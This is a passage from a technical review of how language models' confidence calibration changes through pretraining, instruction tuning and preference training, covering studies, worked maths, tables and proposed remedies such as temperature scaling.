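The measured effect of model size was similar, with exponents of about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. At those rates, going from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters would reduce the error by about 22% for text and 77% for code. The error fell somewhat faster with size in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with exponents of about −0.13 and −0.35. Three data sets are too few to confirm the theory, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but all four families improve slowly on text.

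Lowering the temperature during generation reduces the entropy, but it also raises the log loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to text that people write. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their method lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to very uncertain text. It is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

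Language models can also fail in a different way when the text itself describes the odds. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, wrote sentences in which someone draws a marble at random from, say, 98 blue and 99 red ones. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. This test compares the model's probabilities with the odds in the text rather than with how often its answers are right, the standard used so far.

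GPT-4o and the other models in Lovering and colleagues' main results are all chat models. The evidence on base models is more mixed. On the marble problems, eight base models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30 to 54%, because the sentence could continue in many other ways. The score measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so this missing probability counts as error. With 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a model that gave the two colours 38% in total, in the right proportion, would score 0.46. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave them 38% on average and scored 0.55, so much of its error may come from the missing probability.

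The base models did much better at drawing a whole number at random from a short range. They put 82 to 96% of their probability on valid numbers, and their distances were 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for the chat versions of the same models. But their probabilities did not depend only on the odds. On the marble problems, the base models' errors were larger when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large public collection of text, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71.

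## The loss of calibration after instruction and preference tuning (2022 onward)

Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained with RLHF in 2022, but the best-known evidence that later training damages calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They show GPT-4 before and after post-training, meaning all the training that follows pretraining. Both use the same subset of MMLU's four-option questions and treat the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. ECE rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. The model hadn't become less capable, since its average score on multiple-choice exam questions was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

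The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 is worse than it looks, because OpenAI scored all four options instead of only the chosen one. Base GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the full MMLU correctly. If a model with that accuracy put all its probability on one letter every time, its confidence would be 0.136 too high on the letters it chose and 0.045 too low on the three times as many letters it rejected, for an ECE of 0.068. The tuned model's ECE was close to that, though it was measured on a subset of MMLU that may have been harder than the rest, and OpenAI didn't publish the accuracy on that subset.

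The diagrams can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration. The second is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. OpenAI also describes extra safety prompts and automatic classifiers that rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It withheld the rest of the training method and gave no calibration results for any intermediate stage.

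A tuned model's confidence can still be useful. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested the released GPT-4 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models may also have differed in post-training. They also had access to base GPT-4 but compared only its accuracy, which was typically 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the released version's.

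### Which step does the damage?

The loss of calibration is usually attributed to RLHF. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), for example, concluded that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2's token probabilities. But it compared the 70-billion-parameter base model with the released chat version, which Meta had also trained on example responses before RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

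Zhu and colleagues tested the two steps separately on the base model LLaMA-7B. For instruction tuning, they used Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. They also used 11,000 single exchanges in English from OpenAssistant, a data set of conversations written by volunteers. They sampled the two sets to the same size, trained for three epochs and measured ECE on next-token prediction, factual names and MMLU.

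Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three tests, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca harmed calibration the most. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch, but its calibration soon worsened. Zhu and colleagues plot the ECEs as bars without printing the values, so the size of these effects is hard to compare with results from other papers.

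They suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more because it is more repetitive. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. Because Alpaca is both synthetic and repetitive, the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

The training method also affected calibration. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. Additional epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA, but visibly more with ordinary fine-tuning.

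Zhu and colleagues started RLHF from the model that had been tuned on Alpaca for three epochs. They trained a reward model on responses ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people, then ran PPO for three more epochs. ECE didn't rise significantly, and it didn't grow as training continued. They conclude that RLHF might not harm calibration further once a model has been instruction-tuned.

However, they used LoRA for RLHF too. Their results show that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning, so it may also have limited the damage from RLHF. The experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning can harm calibration without any reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF harms calibration too.

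Testing one model after each stage of ordinary training is more informative. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with instruction-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral, an open model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tracks an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through pretraining, instruction tuning and DPO, and reports significant overconfidence after DPO.

With stated confidence, the effect of PPO was mixed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with the same model after PPO:

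| Questions | ECE before PPO | ECE after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.861 | 0.884 |

The model answered the maths problems without writing out any steps. An ECE above 0.86 means that it got nearly all of them wrong while stating high confidence, both before and after PPO.

Supervised training on example answers can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained three copies on the same data, one each with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The supervised copy had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included exercises in judging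 answers. Alpaca, by contrast, teaches a model to respond to requests in general and doesn't reward well-calibrated answers to MMLU questions.

Instruction tuning can damage calibration by itself, and the amount of damage depends on the data, the number of epochs and the number of trainable weights. The common claim that RLHF ruins calibration is therefore too narrow. The evidence is divided on whether preference fine-tuning adds further damage.

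### Six open models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked whether some of the loss of calibration comes from the chat format instead of the training. A chat model normally receives its input in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier comparisons had changed the weights and the format together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned versions of the six base models from the previous section twice on MMLU, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option's letter.

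| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
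| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. So tuning accounts for most of the increase in ECE, and a chat model is still overconfident when it gets a plain prompt.

The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It was 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In all three families, the larger model lost less calibration. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are just two models per family and the developers may not have tuned both sizes in the same way.

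Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but these values fit scoring only the chosen letter. A model with 58.1% accuracy that was completely certain of one letter on every question would have an ECE of 0.42 if only the chosen letters counted and 0.21 if all four options did. Gemma 3 4B's ECE was 0.421, and its Brier score of 0.416 also matches the first case. Gemma was therefore almost completely certain of every answer, right or wrong. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's ECE of 0.074, which OpenAI calculated using all four options.

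The paper calls the tuned models "instruction-tuned", but developers typically add preference fine-tuning or other reinforcement learning before release. The experiment can separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, but not the effects of different kinds of training.

### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed each option of each MMLU question either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's. They measured the model's confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

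All six models were more confident in the assistant's answers. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The next table shows the average ECE for the six models, this time over all four options.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
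| Tuned, answer in the assistant's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

This suggests a simple remedy that needs no training or access to the weights. After a model answers a question, the user can paste the answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be correct. When confidence was expressed in phrases, this made the tuned models better calibrated on average than the base models. With P(True), it recovered about half of the lost calibration.

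The benefit of putting the answer in the user's message instead of the assistant's varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of P(True) fell from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly better than the base model's 0.027. For Qwen3 4B, it fell only from 0.214 to 0.212.

Even with the remedy, the confidences were often not very informative. With the answer in the user's message, the tuned models' average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. A model that gives every option 25% would score 0.1875, so only the phrases did better than that. The confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's message and between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's.

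Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats its own answer as reliable because it would otherwise have given a different one. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts, since one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", but this doesn't make the remedy less useful.

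The effect extended beyond multiple-choice questions. On maths word problems, the models were on average 10 to 20 percentage points more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message. On TruthfulQA, the difference was 8 to 11 points. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, where moving the MMLU answers to the user's message lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.11.

### Stated confidence in 2023 and in 2026

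Three years earlier, stated confidence had seemed to be a way to avoid this loss of calibration. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so the researchers used sampled-answer confidence, with ten answers to each question. They compared it with the probability each model stated when asked for its best guess, and with the probability it gave its top guess when asked for four.

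Each cell of the table gives three ECEs: for sampled answers, for one guess and for four guesses.

| Model | Trivia | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
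| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, but the improvement was usually small outside the trivia questions. Asking for four guesses helped much more on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first did not help.

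Lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only its most confident questions, averaged over every possible cutoff. On trivia, Claude 1's score fell from 0.915 with sampled answers to 0.839 with one stated guess, and Llama 2's fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Part of the drop may come from differences in answer accuracy, because the most common of ten sampled answers can be more accurate than a single guess.

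In the 2026 results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six models had a higher ECE with stated percentages than with P(True) in the chat format. Tian and colleagues had found the reverse for ChatGPT on all three question sets, using samples to estimate P(True).

Much of the contradiction comes from which answers the models had to rate. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's own preferred answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the model rate all four options, three of which are always wrong. Suppose a model gets 73% of questions right and states 90% confidence in any answer presented as its own. If it rates only the answers it actually gives, its ECE is 0.17. If it rates all four options, of which 25% are correct, its ECE is 0.65. Qwen3 4B, which answered 73.0% of the questions correctly, had an ECE of 0.654 with stated percentages. Rating every option can reveal that a model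 gives high confidence to any answer presented as its own, but it exaggerates the model's miscalibration on the answers it actually gives.

The form of the question matters too. A model that lists four guesses in one response can divide its confidence among them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, so the model had no other ratings for comparison.

The scoring method isn't the whole explanation, because a newer open model was also overconfident in its own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) logs Qwen3-14B answering trivia questions during 437 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was meant to improve the model's stated confidence, but the runs were only lightly tuned. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. It was almost exactly the difference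 between the two averages throughout, and it changed only because accuracy changed.

A model that reports about 92% confidence on nearly every question will look well calibrated on questions it mostly gets right and badly overconfident on harder ones. This may partly explain why the 2023 models looked so well calibrated on trivia. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's stated confidence was much lower on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, though still too high. Tian and colleagues also found that the ability to state confidence varied between models and that the improvement was least consistent for Llama 2, the only open model they tested. The 2023 results for large proprietary models may not carry over to small open ones.

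### What developers publish about tuned models

Few before-and-after comparisons have followed OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All report results on dozens of tests, but none reports calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

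They argue that the omission is a matter of convention, because most of these tests already mark each answer right or wrong and a developer would only need to record a confidence next to it. Outside researchers can make the comparison for open models, since both the base and the tuned weights are public, but usually not for proprietary models, because the base model is not available. The GPT-5.2 experiment, for instance, gives only the differences between the two ways of presenting an answer, not the model's ECE in either case or how much of its calibration it lost in post-training.

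## Why pretraining produces calibration and reward training can destroy it

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its log loss on those questions by giving a little less probability to every text that expresses its most common answer and a little more to all other texts. Pretraining minimizes log loss, so it should already have made this adjustment, along with similar ones at every other level of confidence.

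The explanation covers sampled-answer confidence, which groups answers by meaning. Calibration of this confidence is more surprising than calibration of next-token probabilities, because log loss does not depend on which texts mean the same thing.

To lower its confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, the model multiplies the probability of every text with the leading answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other text by 4/3. The leading answer is right 60% of the time, so the average log loss changes by

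$$-0.6 \ln\tfrac{6}{7} - 0.4 \ln\tfrac{4}{3} = 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023.$$

The model doesn't have to learn anything new about any of the questions to make this gain.

### Calibration as the absence of easy improvements

Nakkiran and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its leading answer and $a(c)$ its accuracy at that confidence. An adjustment assigns a number $\tau(c)$ between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. It multiplies the probability of every text with the leading answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers its log loss on them.

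The reason is short. At confidence $c$, an adjustment of size $\tau$ changes the average loss by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\left(c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c\right) - a(c)\,\tau.$$

The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a(c)$, the model's overconfidence. If the slope isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss. Because the function is convex, a slope of zero means the model is already at the minimum. In the example, the slope is 0.1, and the best adjustment is $\tau = -0.44$, which lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6.

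This doesn't yet show that pretraining produces calibration. That takes two further claims, and Nakkiran and colleagues present the whole chain as a conjecture.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no loss-lowering adjustment that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement |
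| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed | Proof that they are easy to compute, not that training finds them |

The assumption rests on a weaker statement, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. The assumption is fairly mild because it doesn't require pretraining to find the best possible model.

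The last claim is needed because a language model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it must change its probabilities from the first token onwards, before the wording is fixed. This requires an estimate, at each point in the text, of how likely the leading answer still is. A small circuit can then use those estimates to turn the original next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones.

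Even if all three claims hold, the argument covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it could fail on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. It also covers only the confidence in the leading answer, because calibrating the whole list of probabilities would involve far too many possible adjustments for a model to learn.

The loss also has to be low on new data, not just on the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are less reliably calibrated than base language models. Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on held-out text rises, but they often train image classifiers past that point because the classification error is still falling. This explanation is consistent with the ResNets whose test loss rose late in training, and with the calibration generalization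 gap of networks that memorize their data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a coarser version of the argument. They compare how often the model assigns a probability above a single threshold to its own texts and to real texts. The size of the difference equals the slope of the loss when the model rescales the probabilities above the threshold, so pretraining should make it small. They also prove that a base model that passes this check must produce some falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that replied "I don't know" to all such questions would avoid the errors but fail the check, because its texts would no longer resemble the training data. Its confidence could still match its accuracy on the questions it did answer, so a model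 can fail this check without being miscalibrated in the sense used here.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used trivia questions, harder factual questions (SimpleQA), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and a set of mostly competition-level maths problems (OpenMathInstruct). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, after written reasoning. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, and they sampled 50 responses per question. They measured calibration with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05, which makes it behave much like ECE with bins of that width.

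Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts. Across these models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models had lower ECE, but those results used the probabilities of option letters.

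Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Their calibration error had little relation to their accuracy, except that higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence.

The clearest evidence about training comes from three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned copy, and that copy after further training with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning minimizes log loss and DPO doesn't. The last two versions differ only in the DPO training, but the comparison covers a single model family. The result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning alone can harm calibration, because minimizing log loss on a small set of synthetic instructions favours calibration on similar text, not necessarily on MMLU.

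Written reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is correct, but its confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and average confidence is about 60%. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the subject matter doesn't explain the underconfidence. Tuned models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

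According to the theory, a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts writing, so it can't make the required adjustment at the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles of answer on the grade-school problems. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small LoRA add-on to reproduce the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers were correct. Where the add-on came close, the original model was well calibrated. The matches were poor, and calibration was worse, when models reasoned in writing and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but the correlation comes from one model family and one set of problems. Much of it may also reflect the difference between reasoning and answering immediately, which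 could affect calibration for other reasons.

### How reward training changes probabilities

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but it doesn't predict overconfidence either. The usual RLHF objective shows how overconfidence can arise. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the base model or its instruction-tuned version:

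$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the trained model gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. Collecting the terms turns the objective into

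$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions about preferences hold, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

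Each response's probability therefore grows or shrinks by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. The effect on calibration depends on which responses earn high rewards. Suppose the reward rises with the reference model's own log probability, so that $r(y) = \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ plus a constant. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

Some relation of this kind is plausible, because a calibrated model's more probable answers are right more often and people tend to prefer right answers. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.5, the power is 2.5, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. The leading answer is the same, so it is still right 60% of the time. The model is now overconfident by 0.24.

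Raising probabilities to the power 2.5 is the same as multiplying the logits by 2.5, so a temperature of 2.5 undoes it exactly. An image classifier whose logits have grown too large is miscalibrated in the same way.

The reward could instead depend on tone or style. In the last two columns of the table, a bonus quadruples the weight of whichever answer happens to be in the preferred style.

| Answer | Reference model | Raised to the power 2.5 | Bonus for the first answer | Bonus for the second answer |
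|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

No single temperature can correct either column. When the first answer gets the bonus, a temperature of 3 restores the ratio between the first and second answers, but the ratio between the second and third is already correct, and only a temperature of 1 preserves it. When the second answer gets the bonus, it becomes the model's top choice, and temperature scaling can't change which answer ranks first.

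Temperature scaling can help test how much of the damage is uniform sharpening, but the results are mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of one of their RLHF models, as expected if the sharpening was uniform. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, however, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a DPO version of Mistral 7B from 0.201 to 0.080, and that of a DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.195 to 0.113. Some of the remaining error may predate DPO, so not all of it is evidence against uniform sharpening.

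Pure sharpening leaves every answer the same, so a change in accuracy would show that tuning does something more. GPT-4's average score on exam questions barely changed during RLHF, which is consistent with pure sharpening. But tuning raised the accuracy of all six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, even with the same prompt, so it must have changed some answers as well as the confidence in them.

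Real training may also end up far from the ideal optimum. If the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for any other, the formula multiplies the probability of every valid response by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that a model unable to represent this ideal distribution tends to concentrate on a few valid responses when the penalty is weak. Always giving one valid response earns the full reward, and a weak penalty does little to discourage it. This concentration would make a model overconfident in the sampled-answer sense whenever its most likely response to a new question was wrong.

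### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Reward models can also favour confident language directly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how a reward model could learn to reward confident wording if such wording and correct answers tend to occur together in the base model's responses. Training would then reinforce the confident wording.

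*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found such a preference by adding random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from RewardBench, a collection of paired better and worse responses. When two copies of the same response differed only in the score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when the response was bad. Attaching a high score to the worse response of a pair and a low score to the better one made the reward models rate the worse response higher much more often. A DPO model, which contains an implicit reward model, had the same bias.

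This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but plain PPO's effect on stated confidence is also mixed beyond the three question sets in the previous section. Across six question sets, each tested with and without written reasoning, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its ECE rose on five of the six sets, by less than 0.02 each time.

The results for Llama on CommonsenseQA help explain this. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

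| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.93 |
| Plus PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.94 |
| Plus PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 | 1.00 |

Plain PPO appears to have raised confidence by about one percentage point and accuracy by nearly five, so ECE fell. The model's stated confidence was already very high after instruction tuning, so it had little room to rise.

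The last row is a better test of the bias, because plain PPO used no prompts that asked for a confidence score and so gave the reward model few chances to reward a high one. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts included such a request, Llama learned to state almost complete certainty on nearly every question, and its AUROC fell almost to chance level. Correcting the reward model's bias lowered ECE again, which also suggests that the reward model was the cause. On TruthfulQA, however, the added requests raised Llama's ECE from 0.425 to 0.548 but slightly lowered Mistral's, from 0.334 to 0.323.

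A preference for confident wording explains a model's stated confidence better than it explains token probabilities. If every answer is equally likely to come with confident wording, rewarding that wording makes the model sound surer without changing the probability of any answer. The preference would have to favour some answers over others to explain GPT-4's overconfidence in multiple-choice option letters.

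### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people disagree about which response is best. Reward models usually assume that the share of people who favour a response is proportional to $e^{r}$. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, maximizing the reward without a penalty produces a model that always gives that response.

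The penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times the share of people who favour it. If the reference model and the public are both split 70 to 30, the trained model is split about 84 to 16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the majority's choice more than 99.9% of the time. This happens even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model disregards minority preferences.

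Mathematically, this is the sharpening derived above with a reward that comes from people's preferences, so it isn't a separate cause. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* adds the claim that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions. On this account, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one option letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

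The evidence for this transfer is indirect. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tuned by RLHF or DPO, had ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 on a mixture of question sets. Preference collapse could explain this, but so could other causes of overconfidence, and the paper's main experiments test repairs, not causes. The researchers also chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests, so post-training doesn't always cause preference collapse on multiple-choice questions.

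### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues look for the cause in how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and the other gave only partial credit for abstaining.

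They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, each mistake loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining, which earns zero.

This explains why models guess, but guessing isn't the same as overconfidence. A model that answered every question but stated 40% confidence in its doubtful answers would lose no points under ordinary grading and could be perfectly calibrated.

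The same grading, which rewards only correctness, does push directly against calibration when confidence is measured from token probabilities or repeated samples. Suppose the reference model's probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and are calibrated. If it samples its answers, it scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average. After sharpening to 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, it scores 0.55. Always giving the most likely answer scores 0.60, the highest possible, but the model then puts 100% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, which log loss would penalize heavily.

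*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small Qwen and Gemma models under several reward schemes. Rewarding only correctness left the models overconfident. For Qwen 2.5 3B, rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration, as expected of a proper scoring rule. The other models followed a similar trend, except Qwen 3 4B on one set of maths problems, where many responses were in an invalid format.

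That is direct evidence that the choice of reward affects calibration. It is weaker evidence for Kalai and colleagues' broader claim that benchmarks keep models guessing, because that claim depends on how developers use benchmark scores when training and selecting models. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on the grading rules and don't train models under different rules.

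## Restoring calibration in preference-tuned models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was poorly calibrated. Simply dividing its logits by 2.5 brought its calibration curves close to the diagonal on three evaluations. This fits the uniform sharpening described in the previous section, as does an earlier test of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

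The experiment was brief, and Kadavath and colleagues published curves without error values, so we can't tell how much miscalibration remained. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Later methods vary the temperature from token to token, find it without labelled data, or train the model again.

### A temperature for each token

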